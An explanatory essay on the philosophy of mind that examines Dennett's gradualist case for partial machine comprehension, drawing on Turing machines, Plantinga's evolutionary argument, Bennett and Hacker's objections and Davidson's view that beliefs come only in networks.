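# Can a machine understand in part? Gradualist and all-or-nothing views of minds

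## The question and Dennett's argument of 2009

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a machine can understand anything, and about whether it is possible to understand only a little. A pocket calculator is about the simplest case. When someone enters 347 times 29, it shows 10,063, and it does as well with any other pair of numbers that fits on its display. Most people would say that it understands nothing about multiplication. Some would say that it has a very small part of the understanding of a schoolchild, who also knows that 29 boxes of 347 nails hold 10,063 nails. Hardly anyone would say that it understands multiplication as well as we do. People are much less sure which answer to give about a program that translates Spanish newspapers into readable English.

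A few terms help to keep the disagreement in view. *Competence* means the ability to do a task reliably, whatever does or does not lie behind it. *Comprehension*, a synonym of understanding, means a grasp of what a task, a sentence or a subject is about, and *partial comprehension* is comprehension that is more than none and less than full. The calculator plainly has competence at multiplication. The dispute is over its comprehension. (Whether it feels anything is a separate matter.)

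*Gradualism* is the view that there are real intermediate cases between having no mind and having a full one. The *all-or-nothing view* is that there are none. The *no-comprehension claim* is that a given machine comprehends nothing, however competent it is. A gradualist can accept this claim about the calculator and reject it about the translation program. Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view could believe that some machine has a full mind. But if they think the translation program lacks one, they have to conclude that it comprehends nothing, and better translations alone will not change that conclusion.

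The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for gradualism in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), with machines as his main evidence. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June, after a January colloquium on two centuries of Darwin. Most of the paper is about evolution. The argument about machines takes up a single paragraph and depends on two ideas that Dennett sets out earlier.

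### Two inversions of reasoning

The phrase "strange inversion of reasoning" in the title comes from R. B. MacKenzie, a hostile critic of Darwin. MacKenzie complained in 1868 that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", so that something could produce a perfect machine without knowing how to make one. Dennett accepts the description, but not as a criticism. Before Darwin, people explained well-made things as the work of a cleverer maker. Dennett calls this the trickle-down theory of creation, with God at the top and people, ants and pebbles further down. Darwin's theory instead starts at the bottom, with simple replicators. Variants that work better leave more copies, and nothing in the process understands why they work better.

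Dennett illustrates this with the cuckoo chick, which pushes the host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. There is a good reason for the behaviour, but the chick doesn't need to know it. The larva of the caddis fly makes a food sieve whose features closely resemble those of a lobster trap. Lobster trap designers can explain the features, and some have done so in a patent application. Neither the larva nor natural selection represents the reasons for the sieve. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales".

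The mathematician Alan Turing made the other inversion. Computers were once people who did calculations for scientists and engineers. Many were women, many had degrees in mathematics, and they understood arithmetic. Turing noticed in 1936 that the work did not require this understanding. What a human computer does at any moment depends on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind, so a table of rules that covers every combination of symbol and state can replace her.

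A small example shows how little such a table demands. Let a paper tape carry three strokes, a blank and two more strokes, to stand for 3 + 2. A device reads one square at a time, starting at the leftmost stroke in state A, and follows five rules:

- In state A, on a stroke, move right.
- In state A, on a blank, write a stroke, move right and change to state B.
- In state B, on a stroke, move right.
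- In state B, on a blank, move left and change to state C.
- In state C, on a stroke, erase it and stop.

Five strokes remain on the tape. The same rules add any two whole numbers, but none of them refers to numbers or addition. Whatever follows the rules only has to tell a stroke from a blank and keep track of its current state.

Dennett echoes MacKenzie when he writes that, to be a perfect computing machine, "it is not requisite to know what arithmetic is". He calls such machines "Absolutely Ignorant", though they do arithmetic perfectly. A machine that can do arithmetic can also follow equally simple instructions for anything else that is computable. This claim rests on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that a person could carry out by following definite steps. Nobody can prove the thesis, because the notion of a definite procedure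 is intuitive, but almost everyone accepts it. Dennett concludes that Turing foresaw "a traversable path from Absolute Ignorance to Artificial Intelligence", made up of many small improvements in design.

Nine years later, in *Comment on Schliesser*, Dennett (2018) still described the two inversions as "sibling species". They share an order of explanation. In a talk for the video publisher Big Think, he gave the example of parents who look down on drill and rote learning and send their children to university to acquire comprehension, assuming that competence will follow. He thinks they have it backwards, because comprehension is an effect of many competences and not an independent source of them.

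The 2009 paper uses a pejorative term, "mind creationists", for people who reject Turing's inversion. Dennett says the best known are Roger Penrose and John Searle, who argues that following rules gives no understanding at all. He accuses both mind creationists and the creationists who reject Darwin of looking for a "skyhook", his word for a feature of the living world that could not have developed through a series of simpler ancestors. Instead, he says, they keep finding "cranes", which are ordinary products of evolution, such as sex or language, that make further evolution faster.

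### Plantinga's argument and the reply from the senses

Dennett brings machines into the paper while answering Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion who argues that nobody can rationally believe in both naturalism and evolution. The two men debated at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Chicago in February 2009, and their exchange grew into a short 2011 book, *Science and Religion*. Plantinga had already given a brief version of the argument in *Dennett's Dangerous Idea, Part 2*, his 1996 review of one of Dennett's books. There he quotes Darwin's "horrid doubt" about whether anyone should trust convictions that developed from the minds of lower animals.

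In Plantinga's argument, N is naturalism, the view that there is no such person as God or anything like God. E is the proposition that our cognitive faculties arose in the way that current evolutionary theory describes. R is the proposition that those faculties are reliable, which means that most of the beliefs they produce are true. His first premise is that P(R|N&E), the probability that our faculties are reliable given that naturalism and evolution are both true, is low. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has what philosophers call a defeater for R, a reason to give up the belief that R is true. Plantinga holds that nothing can remove this defeater. Since every belief comes from one's own faculties, he concludes that the defeater extends to all of one's beliefs, including the belief in N and E, which makes that belief self-defeating.

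Plantinga argues that the probability is low because natural selection acts on behaviour, and many different sets of beliefs and desires lead to the same behaviour. In *Evolution versus Naturalism* (2010), he imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who escapes a tiger by running away. Paul may run because he believes the tiger is dangerous, or because he believes it is a large friendly cat, wants to pet it, and thinks the best way to pet it is to run away from it.

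In an essay on the website Internet Infidels, *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007), Plantinga puts rough figures on the argument. Let C be the possibility that the content of a belief, what the belief is about, helps to cause behaviour. Then

P(R|N&E) = P(R|N&E&C) × P(C|N&E) + P(R|N&E&¬C) × P(¬C|N&E)

and with his estimates this comes to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. He does not offer these numbers as measurements; in the later paper he calls the very idea of a calculation laughable and asks only for vague estimates. Most of the work is in the 0.7. If content were certain to play a part in causing behaviour, the same estimates would give 0.9. Plantinga sets P(C|N&E) as low as 0.3 because, if a belief is a structure of neurons, he finds it hard to see how its content could move a muscle when its electrical properties already do so. A reader who finds all these figures arbitrary does not escape,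 he adds, because it is enough that the probability is "inscrutable". Nobody would rely on a thermometer from a factory whose owner is known to sabotage some of the instruments, even without any idea of how many. The meaning of the probabilities is itself in dispute: Neels (2021) argues that views Plantinga defends elsewhere restrict how he can interpret them, and that the argument therefore applies less widely than he thinks.

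Dennett replies that the first premise is false, and he argues by comparing sense organs with other organs. Throughout the vertebrates, hearts are highly reliable pumps and lungs reliably put oxygen into the blood. Eyes and ears are likewise highly reliable, though not perfect, at gathering information about distant things. Each species has eyes that suit its needs, so an eagle's are very unlike a frog's. Animals that get things right generally fare better than animals whose senses mislead them. Dennett sees that this could look circular, since it relies on natural selection to defend the reliability of the organs, which is what is in doubt. He answers that scientists have checked the organs by independent engineering measures, including how sharp the eagle's vision and the owl's hearing are, and how finely electric eels and echolocating bats tell things apart.

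Plantinga objects in general to evidence of this kind. He says that someone who doubts her own faculties gains nothing by having them checked at a laboratory, because she has to rely on those same faculties to believe that the laboratory exists and that it gave her a good report. But this objection has force only once she has a reason for doubt. The first premise was supposed to supply that reason, and Dennett attacks the premise directly.

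But Dennett's evidence does not show that animals have true beliefs. Measurements of an owl's hearing show how accurately it can locate a rustle in the grass. Plantinga could accept every such measurement and still ask whether the owl's beliefs, if it has any, are true, because on his account a nervous system can steer an animal well whatever the animal believes. Dennett addresses this in a parenthesis, where he says that the eyes and ears provoke beliefs or, for readers reluctant to use that word, "information states". His argument therefore depends largely on whether accurate information states can gradually become true beliefs.

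### The imagined sceptics and Dennett's answer

Dennett anticipates that sceptics could reject his reply by saying that no gradual path leads to truth-tracking, the forming of beliefs that follow the facts, because there are no "quasi-believers" or "proto-thinkers" along the way: "you either have a full-blown mind or you don't." This all-or-nothing view would be a problem for him because natural selection works by small changes. If nothing can believe or understand in part, small changes can't lead through partial believers to full ones, and the mind has to arrive in a single jump, which would be a skyhook.

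Dennett attributes this claim to unnamed sceptics, not to Plantinga, whose argument does not need it. The creatures in Plantinga's thought experiment already hold beliefs and draw inferences, and he asks only how many of those beliefs are likely to be true. Plantinga writes that a neural structure acquires content once it reaches "a certain level of complexity", but he does not say whether content could come in degrees. Donald Davidson, who argued that beliefs come only in whole networks, is a more natural source for the view.

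Dennett's answer runs to a few sentences, which divide into three steps:

1. Turing's insight has given us devices that discriminate, predict and analyse, and these devices are examples of partial comprehension.
2. We may insist that such devices have competence without comprehension, but as their competence grows, the claim that they have no comprehension at all becomes less persuasive.
3. Parts that are not alive and that comprehend nothing make up all the other competences of living things, so there is no reason to expect comprehension to be an exception.

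If even one device comprehends in part, the all-or-nothing view is false, so step 1 alone would answer the sceptics. Dennett calls the examples "undeniable", but he names no device in the passage and does not say what a device must do to count as an example, beyond impressive work at tasks of these kinds.

Step 2 is for a reader who denies that the same devices are examples. This reader accepts that the devices are competent but claims that they comprehend nothing. Dennett says that this claim "sounds less and less persuasive" as the competence "grows and grows". He is describing how the claim's believability changes, and does not say that the claim is contradictory or that any particular achievement would refute it.

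In step 3, Dennett turns from machines to biology. Our cells contain trillions of what he calls protein robots. Some are motor proteins that haul loads, and others proofread, snip or join. None of them is alive or understands anything, yet a living body's abilities come from the combined work of such parts. He ends by asking, "[W]hy should comprehension itself be the lone exception?"

Dennett's three steps account only for partial comprehenders. To explain full human understanding, he adds language and culture, which he counts among the great cranes of evolution. Words let people accurately pass on recipes, formulas and techniques that they only half understand, so later generations can start from what earlier ones worked out. He compares this with the history of the straightedge. Toolmakers use one straightedge to make the next, but the series began with crude tools and reached finer tolerances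 over time. He says science improved our beliefs in a similar way and has corrected hundreds of imperfections in our animal equipment. This completes his reply to Plantinga by explaining how reliable scientific beliefs could grow out of senses that were only fairly reliable.

Within a couple of pages, Dennett describes the simplest machines as absolutely ignorant and later ones as comprehending in part. The later machines might differ in doing many more kinds of task, or in what goes on inside them when they do a task. Greater accuracy cannot be the difference, because the ignorant machine already does arithmetic perfectly. When Dennett says that Turing's machines take instructions in terms they "understand", he puts the word in quotation marks, which leaves it unclear whether he means the lowest degree of real understanding or is only using a manner of speaking.

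Dennett would probably resist a demand for the exact point at which comprehension begins. He says that we have no everyday words for "semi-understood quasi-beliefs", and that we have the same trouble saying just when a young child understands numbers. He thinks there is "no good, principled answer" to how much a person has to know to understand her own concepts. A gradualist does not need a sharp starting point, just as someone who thinks children learn arithmetic gradually need not name the day a child first understood it. But a gradualist does have to say what the later machine has some of and the adding machine has none of, and the 2009 paper offers little on this beyond the growth of competence itself.

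## How comprehension might be built from parts that have none

In the third step of his 2009 argument, Dennett asks why comprehension should be the one ability of living things that uncomprehending parts cannot produce. Many of his opponents accept that such parts produce it in humans. John Searle, for example, holds that consciousness is a property of the brain, and he does not suppose that single brain cells understand. It is harder to see how the parts produce comprehension, and whether something with only a few of them would comprehend a little.

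### Adding two and three

The machine that adds strokes on a tape is small enough to check by hand. Its five rules fit in a table:

| State | On a stroke | On a blank |
|---|---|---|
| A | move right | write a stroke, move right, change to B |
| B | move right | move left, change to C |
| C | erase it and stop | (never arises) |

Let the tape carry two strokes, a blank and three strokes, for 2 + 3, and let every later square be blank. The machine starts on square 1 in state A. With I for a stroke and _ for a blank, the run goes like this:

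| Step | State | Square | Symbol | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | stroke | move right | `II_III_` |
| 2 | A | 2 | stroke | move right | `II_III_` |
| 3 | A | 3 | blank | write a stroke, move right, change to B | `IIIIII_` |
| 4 | B | 4 | stroke | move right | `IIIIII_` |
| 5 | B | 5 | stroke | move right | `IIIIII_` |
| 6 | B | 6 | stroke | move right | `IIIIII_` |
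| 7 | B | 7 | blank | move left, change to C | `IIIIII_` |
| 8 | C | 6 | stroke | erase it and stop | `IIIII__` |

Five strokes remain. For any two numbers m and n, the run takes m + n + 3 steps. The tape starts with m + n strokes and a gap. Filling the gap gives an unbroken row of m + n + 1 strokes, and erasing the last one leaves m + n, the correct sum.

The rules contain none of this reasoning about numbers, and the machine does not count the strokes. It stays in state A as it passes the first row of strokes, so its state is the same after two strokes as after two thousand. Whether it adds depends partly on how people read the tape. Some textbooks write zero as one stroke, one as two strokes, and so on, so that zero leaves a visible mark. Under that convention, the tape starts with 1 and 2 and ends with 4, so the same eight steps give the wrong sum.

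A designer can build a multiplying machine from just an adding machine and a part that counts repetitions. To multiply 347 by 29, the larger machine adds 347 to a running total 29 times.

### From clever systems to simple parts

Dennett usually works from the whole down to the parts. If we say that a woman understands a question because a part of her brain understands it, we have explained nothing, because we still have to explain how that part understands. Philosophers call the inner understander a homunculus, or little man, and the worry is that each one needs another inside it. In a passage from the 1970s, which *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes at length, Dennett answers by making each homunculus less clever than the one that contains it. He describes a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer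 first divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, then divides each of these into a team of duller workers, and so on down to workers who need only "the intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when directed to". A machine can do this work, so no further homunculus is needed.

A program asked for the next train to Leeds has to find the place name in the question, look up the departures for that place, and pick the earliest one after the present time. It does this last job by comparing departure times in pairs. To compare 14:05 with 13:50, it goes through the digits from the left until it finds a pair that differ, here the 4 and the 3. In binary, the machine makes each comparison with a circuit of a few switches that puts out a signal only when its first input is on and its second is off. The circuit has nothing to do with trains or time. At each level,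 several easier jobs replace a harder one, and the way the designer has connected them explains the rest.

Dennett used to treat neurons as the clerks at the bottom of the series. By 2017 he thought neurons play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles", and he moved the machine-like parts down a level, to the motor proteins and other molecules inside each cell. Gessell and De Brigard, two of his former students, review some of the evidence for this. Neurons send signals through direct links between cells as well as across synapses. They can release chemicals into the surrounding space and so influence a whole circuit, and they seem able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time.

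Gessell and De Brigard think the change creates a difficulty. Suppose a network of neurons has the job of predicting some property P and checking whether it is there. A psychologist who starts from the top and divides memory into encoders and retrievers may find no part whose job concerns P. The levels found by working down would then not match the levels found by working up from neurons.

Their objection does not affect the main claim, since a person could still consist of molecules that understand nothing. But it counts against the idea that each level has slightly less of whatever the level above it has. If a neuron in some sense wants energy and connections, that is not a small part of its owner's wish to catch a train. The levels in the train program match because a programmer designed them to, whereas nothing about evolution would make them match in a person.

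### What "sorta" allows

Dennett uses the word "sorta" to describe what the parts do. A part of a chess program sorta wants to protect the queen, and a part of the train program sorta knows which of two times is later. In his 2012 *Atlantic* essay "A Perfect and Beautiful Machine", Dennett calls this the "sorta operator" and treats it as the counterpart of gradualism in biology, where mammals descend from sorta mammals and dogs from sorta dogs. He writes that we need Darwin's gradualism to explain the difference between an ape and an apple, and Turing's to explain the difference between a humanoid robot and a hand calculator.

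The word "sorta" is meant to help engineers keep track of both a part's structure and its job in the system. If the part does its job well enough, an engineer working on the next level up can treat it as a building block with that ability and ignore its insides. For example, whoever writes the part that picks the earliest train can assume that another part sorta knows which of two times is later.

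A blog post that borrows the essay's title, *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2013), disputes this distinction. It says that anyone with an engineering background can see that what a circuit is and what it does are the same. The circuit does what its designers specified, unless it has bugs. But the exception for bugs largely supports Dennett, because a circuit with a broken switch still has the job of comparing digits, and we can call its output wrong only because we can describe that job separately from the wiring. The blogger does have a point, though, because "sorta knows" adds no fact about a working circuit that is missing from a full specification.

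### A ladder of creatures

To explain how evolution got from such parts to people, Dennett sketches a series of four kinds of creature, which he calls the Tower of Generate and Test. At every level, one process produces variants and another weeds them out.

Thin ice on a pond illustrates the differences between Dennett's four kinds of creature. A Darwinian creature is born with its habits. If its kind now avoids thin ice, it is because those with different habits drowned. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learns by trial and error. It steps on the ice, gets wet, and steps on ice less often afterwards. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, has an internal model of its surroundings and can try the step in that model first, so it can reject a bad idea without getting wet. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory,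 also has words and other thinking tools from its culture. It has heard how thick ice must be to carry a person, and it can ask whether the figure holds for salt water. Dennett thinks only humans are fully Gregorian.

Dennett warns that if competence without comprehension can explain what an animal does, we should not credit it with comprehension. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck calls this rule Dennett's Canon, after a similar one that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), she argues that any such rule depends on assumptions about what kinds of minds there are and how they evolved, and asks what Dennett assumes.

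He may agree with Darwin, who wrote that "numberless gradations" fill the gap between the mind of an ape and that of the lowest fish. On Clatterbuck's reading, Darwin thought that all minds run on the same few processes, chiefly the association of ideas, and differ only in how strongly these work. Strengthening an ape's memory, attention and powers of association enough would therefore produce a human mind. Clatterbuck finds this implausible, because association probably cannot explain much of human thinking, or even of animal thinking. And if strengthening existing traits were enough, human-like minds should have evolved in other species too.

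Lloyd Morgan's own account divided minds into separate levels of instinct, intelligence and reason. Clatterbuck thinks this captures the real differences between minds but makes it hard to explain how one level evolved into the next. A single mutation would have to produce an enormous change. If many small changes were responsible instead, the levels would no longer be sharply separated, and all the changes would have to fit into the six million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

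She thinks Dennett relies on a third kind of process, which biologists call a major transition. Lines with separate histories join and can then do things that none could do alone. The first complex cell arose this way, when simpler cells joined. In Dennett's account of the human mind, the brains of Popperian animals are one line and words are the other. Words spread from head to head a little like viruses, and those that brought some benefit stayed.

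Clatterbuck asks what chooses among the options a Popperian creature's model produces, if the creature does not understand the model and no homunculus inside it judges the results. She also doubts that words can explain as much as Dennett wants, because a creature may already need to grasp abstract relations between things to gain much from words. If Popperian animals can grasp such relations, Dennett should credit them with some comprehension, but if they cannot, the arrival of words may not explain how we came to grasp them.

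Dennett accepts much of this in his reply in the same journal, *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018). He grants that he had said too little about how creatures moved up the ladder, and he says that his four kinds are deliberately simplified. He wants to keep gradualism, "which abhors giant leaps", while still marking plateaus where a major transition has taken place. So he agrees with Darwin that the steps are small, but he does not think that they only strengthen the same few powers.

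To explain what chooses among the options, Dennett describes creatures between the Skinnerian and Popperian rungs. He suggests that in a simple Popperian animal, feelings rank the options, so that some come with a bad "smell". His example is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill once after eating something avoids the taste from then on. Although the rat seems to have updated a model of the world, experimenters can easily trick it because it relies too mindlessly on the link with smell. Dennett calls the mechanism "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". He adds that people are often no better, as when a scientist dislikes the sound of a hypothesis and never gets round to testing it.

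Dennett denies that speakers must understand words before they can use them. Children use words first and only slowly notice what they are doing, and he thinks our ancestors did the same. Cooperation and shared attention could have developed alongside language, so none of them had to come first. He offers this as a sketch of a possible history. It does not answer Clatterbuck's harder question of whether our ancestors could pick up abstract relations without already grasping some of them.

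Dennett's Canon is hard to reconcile with the first step of his 2009 argument, where he treats machines that discriminate and predict as examples of partial comprehension. We can always explain what a Turing machine does by following its table, without mentioning comprehension, so the Canon, applied strictly, would rule out comprehension in every machine whose workings we know. In his reply to Clatterbuck, Dennett states the rule more mildly. He says we should begin by assuming that an animal lacks *human-level* comprehension, and that comprehension, where it occurs, is "both partial and variable, even in our own species". This version allows that a rat or a machine might comprehend a little, but it gives no reason to think that either does.

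### Half-built wholes

Concluding that a team is good because each of its players is good is a fallacy of composition. Dennett avoids this fallacy because his parts lack comprehension and only the whole has it. A critic can accept this and still deny that a half-built whole half-comprehends. A stone arch carries a load although no single stone is an arch, but half an arch falls down rather than carrying half the load.

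The adding machine has the same feature. Without the rule for state C, it halts with one stroke too many on the tape for every pair of numbers, so 2 + 3 gives six. It keeps four of its five rules but gets no sums right. Its answers are always close, but a calculator that was always wrong by one would not have most of a calculator's competence.

A better gradualist reply is that natural selection never had to preserve half-built animals, because every ancestor was a complete creature that managed to live and breed. The right comparison is therefore with a simpler machine that works, such as one that adds but cannot multiply. An animal that can tell light from shadow with a patch of light-sensitive cells already sees a little. Dennett's rat, with its simple substitute for a model, is meant to be a similar case.

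This deals with the arch only as far as competence goes. Each working ancestor had some competence, but it does not follow that each had some comprehension. The major transitions widen the gap, because in a union like the one that produced complex cells, the important ability may appear only when the parts are together. Someone with an all-or-nothing view can accept every small step and still say that comprehension begins only at the last one, since a gradual path can lead to a property that does not come in degrees. Dennett's best evidence against the all-or-nothing view is that people plainly half-understand many of the words they use. We know this from observing whole speakers, and how their brains are put together adds no further support.

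### Bennett and Hacker's objection

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the language Dennett uses to describe the parts. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accused brain scientists of a "mereological fallacy" (from the Greek word for "part"), which is the error of saying of a part something that makes sense only of the whole. In their view, it is a student, not her brain, who wakes up and notices what the lecturer is talking about. They argue that nobody has given a meaning to the claim that a brain believes something, so the claim is neither true nor false and cannot explain anything.

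In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) object to applying psychological words to the brain because they think those words depend on behaviour. We say that an animal knows or sees something because of what it does, such as moving closer or jumping out of the way. A brain does none of these things, although the animal could not do them without it. Their objection does not depend on the parts being mechanical, since keeping time is wholly mechanical and yet only the whole clock does it, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not.

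Dennett answered in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (Dennett 2007), which Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?* quotes at length. He agrees that it would be a fallacy to attribute full belief to a part of the brain, but says that researchers attribute only an attenuated kind of belief and have good reason to. He thinks researchers have made a surprising discovery, that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. He calls this method the intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. He says that it produces testable hypotheses, and that electrical engineers talk in the same way about household gadgets. He also admits that researchers sometimes take such talk too far, citing work on mental imagery as an example.

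Bennett and Hacker, who replied to Dennett's paper before it was in print, are scathing about "sort of" believing. They ask what anyone can validly infer from an explanation whose premises are only sort of true. They challenge Dennett to describe an experiment showing that a girl's prefrontal cortex sort of believes that the cat is under the sofa. They say that brains are sort of oceans too, since they are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

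The question of which inferences still hold is fair, and it can be answered where "sorta" is useful. If a circuit sorta knows that 14:05 is later than 13:50, we can predict which signal it will send and what will go wrong on the platform if it breaks, but we cannot infer that it will be surprised by a late train. The comparison with oceans supports no such predictions. Bennett and Hacker's complaint stands where nobody can say which inferences still hold, as seems to be true of a prefrontal cortex and a cat.

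Their broader claim, that the existing rules for these words settle the matter, has found less support. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of a 2018 book, that their criticism fails by its own standards, and she adds that neuroscientists who know of it do not endorse it. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, defend Dennett more generally against the charge of changing the subject. They argue that science can help revise the conditions under which a word applies, and that ordinary use does not fix those conditions permanently. That seems right about "belief" in the laboratory. But a gradualist cannot win the argument about machines just by stretching "comprehension" until it covers a calculator, because that would teach us nothing about the calculator.

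The attenuated belief that Dennett defends here is weaker than partial comprehension. He says it lacks many of the everyday connotations of belief, including comprehension, so a part of the brain can "sorta" believe something without comprehending anything. This is consistent with the third step of his argument, which begins with parts that comprehend nothing. But it also means that finding parts that sorta believe things, however many, cannot show that anything comprehends in part.

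Bennett and Hacker's objection to Dennett helps gradualism more than they intended, because it allows for intermediate cases of belief, as long as the believers are whole creatures that can act. Dennett had compared a part of the brain with a young child who sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reject the comparison but accept that the child believes this "in an attenuated sense". She says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, so she passes some of the normal tests for believing it, though she fails others.

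Bennett and Hacker say that attributing thought to a computer is not a mereological fallacy, since a computer is a whole. They still think it is a mistake, because a computer stores information as a filing cabinet does and gives results as a slide rule does, while calculating in the literal sense requires grasping concepts and knowing the rules one is following. This argument is about what understanding requires, and its strength does not depend on whether computers have parts.

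The remaining claim of the third step is that parts with no comprehension can make up something that comprehends. Neither Bennett and Hacker nor Searle denies this. It removes an objection to machine understanding but gives no reason to believe that machines understand. A critic cannot argue that a translation program understands nothing *because* its circuits understand nothing, since our own molecules understand nothing either. The critic has to identify something that a whole person has and the whole program lacks.

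## The argument that beliefs come only in whole networks

In Donald Davidson's view, even the simplest thought requires a large body of connected beliefs and the idea that any of them might be wrong. He thought that people have both and that dogs, mice and chess computers don't. If he is right, no creature or machine could have just one or two beliefs, and it may seem to follow that none could have a small part of a mind.

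Davidson used the word "thought" for every state of believing, hoping, fearing or intending that something is the case. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, because each is directed at something that can be true or false. He developed his argument mainly in three essays, "Thought and Talk" (1975), "Rational Animals" (1982) and "The Emergence of Thought" (1997). It has three premises:

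1. Nobody can have one belief without having many others.
2. Nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be wrong.
3. Nobody can have the concept of belief without having language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs. It has no hopes, fears or intentions either, since these all depend on beliefs. The second and third premises alone are enough for this conclusion. But the claim that beliefs come in networks makes Davidson look like an opponent of gradualism, and he relies on that claim when he argues that believers need the concept of belief.

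### The dog and the oak

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to think. The oak is the oldest tree in view. If the dog believes that the cat has climbed the oak, does it also believe that the cat has climbed the oldest tree in view? In a person these would be two beliefs, since someone who doesn't know the tree's age could have one without the other. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question when it is about a dog.

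Davidson argues that even if the dog's belief is just about that tree, the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and he asks what way would suit a dog. The dog could hardly think of it as a tree without believing a good deal about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. Davidson says that thinking about trees requires no fixed list of beliefs, but if the dog had no such beliefs, there would be no reason to say that its belief was about a tree.

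This shows that we have trouble saying what the dog thinks. It less clearly shows that the dog thinks nothing, since dogs might sort the world in ways English has no words for. Davidson admits that these points suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". Couto (2022) reads him as a sceptic who believes that nobody could ever confirm that a speechless animal thinks, rather than someone who denies that any do. This reading fits his caution in 1982, but it is hard to reconcile with "The Emergence of Thought", where he says outright that dogs have no beliefs.

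Davidson agrees that we can often predict what a dog will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and would be justified but wrong. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies objects that animals behave in many ways we can interpret as reasonable, so Davidson needs an independent argument for giving speech a special place. Davidson's argument about the idea of being wrong is meant to supply one.

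### The parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars reached a similar view in "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962). He argued that a thought is something we can support or criticise, and that we can do this only by the standards of a whole framework of concepts. The framework can't have grown one thought at a time, because nothing outside it would have counted as a thought. Sellars concluded that our ancestors passed from patterns of behaviour to conceptual thinking in a jump.

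Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, compares a person with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any of us, but a person who says the same words also knows that the thing is coloured and not green, and would accept that it is scarlet as a reason for calling it red. The parrot makes none of these connections, so Brandom denies that it has the concept of red. In Davidson's version, a mouse with the right vocal cords learns to say "cheese" without understanding it.

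On this view, greater accuracy won't turn the parrot into a speaker. If Brandom is right, getting better at a single task is poor evidence of comprehension, and we should look at how many tasks are connected and how. But connections can be few or many. A child may know that red things aren't green without knowing that scarlet things are red. Davidson also says that infants utter their first words just as the mouse does, and would never acquire a language if they didn't. So every speaker starts like the parrot and acquires the connections over several years.

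### Taking a network apart

A small invented example makes it easier to see what follows if beliefs depend on other beliefs. Nell is a young child who has watched the chase, and like the dog she missed the swerve. She believes that the cat is up the oak. Suppose that she has only nine other beliefs that bear on this:

| Nell's belief | What she can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The cat ran towards the oak | give her reason for looking there |
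| The oak is a tree | apply what she knows about trees to it |
| Trees have branches that hold small animals | explain why the cat doesn't fall |
| Trees need water | say why the oak might die in a drought |
| Oaks drop acorns | recognise another oak by its acorns |
| Cats are animals | expect the cat to get hungry up there |
| Cats can climb | explain why the cat got away and the dog is stuck |
| Cats scratch | take care when she lifts the cat down |
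| A cat in one tree is not in another | give up the oak when she sees the cat in the maple |

We can first remove the beliefs one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. Without the belief about acorns, Nell knows less about oaks, but she still believes that the cat is up this one. She also still believes this without the belief about water or the one about scratching. Without the belief that cats can climb, she is puzzled about how the cat got there, but people often believe that something happened without knowing how.

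The last belief in the table matters more. Without it, Nell can see the cat in the maple and keep saying it is up the oak, without sensing that the two conflict. It is then hard to say what she is claiming, because her claim no longer rules anything out. But she would still search the oak, bring a ladder and worry about the cat's claws.

Suppose Nell now loses these beliefs a few at a time, and nothing replaces them. She first loses her beliefs about acorns, water and scratching, but still has a recognisable belief about a cat in a tree. Next she loses her beliefs about climbing and branches, and so has no idea how animals get into trees or stay there. Then she forgets that the oak is a tree and that cats are animals. Finally she loses her reason for looking at the oak and the belief that a cat can't be in two trees at once. She may still say "The cat is up the oak", but, like the parrot,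 she says it without believing it. No single removal clearly took her belief away. If she had lost the belief about two trees first, her belief about the cat would have been in doubt much sooner, so counting the beliefs that remain doesn't tell us how close she is to losing this one.

Nothing in the network suggests that any one removal ended the belief, though someone who holds the all-or-nothing view could insist that one did, even if nobody can tell which. A real child has thousands of beliefs about animals and plants, so each removal would matter even less than it does here.

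Davidson himself saw little point in deciding where thought begins. In "The Problem of Objectivity", a 1995 essay in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), he asks how many thoughts a creature needs in order to have any, and answers that "there is a continuum of cases". He also says that some connections between beliefs matter much more than others. His belief that it is raining today adds almost nothing to what his other beliefs about rain are about, but his belief that rain comes from water condensing in the air adds a great deal.

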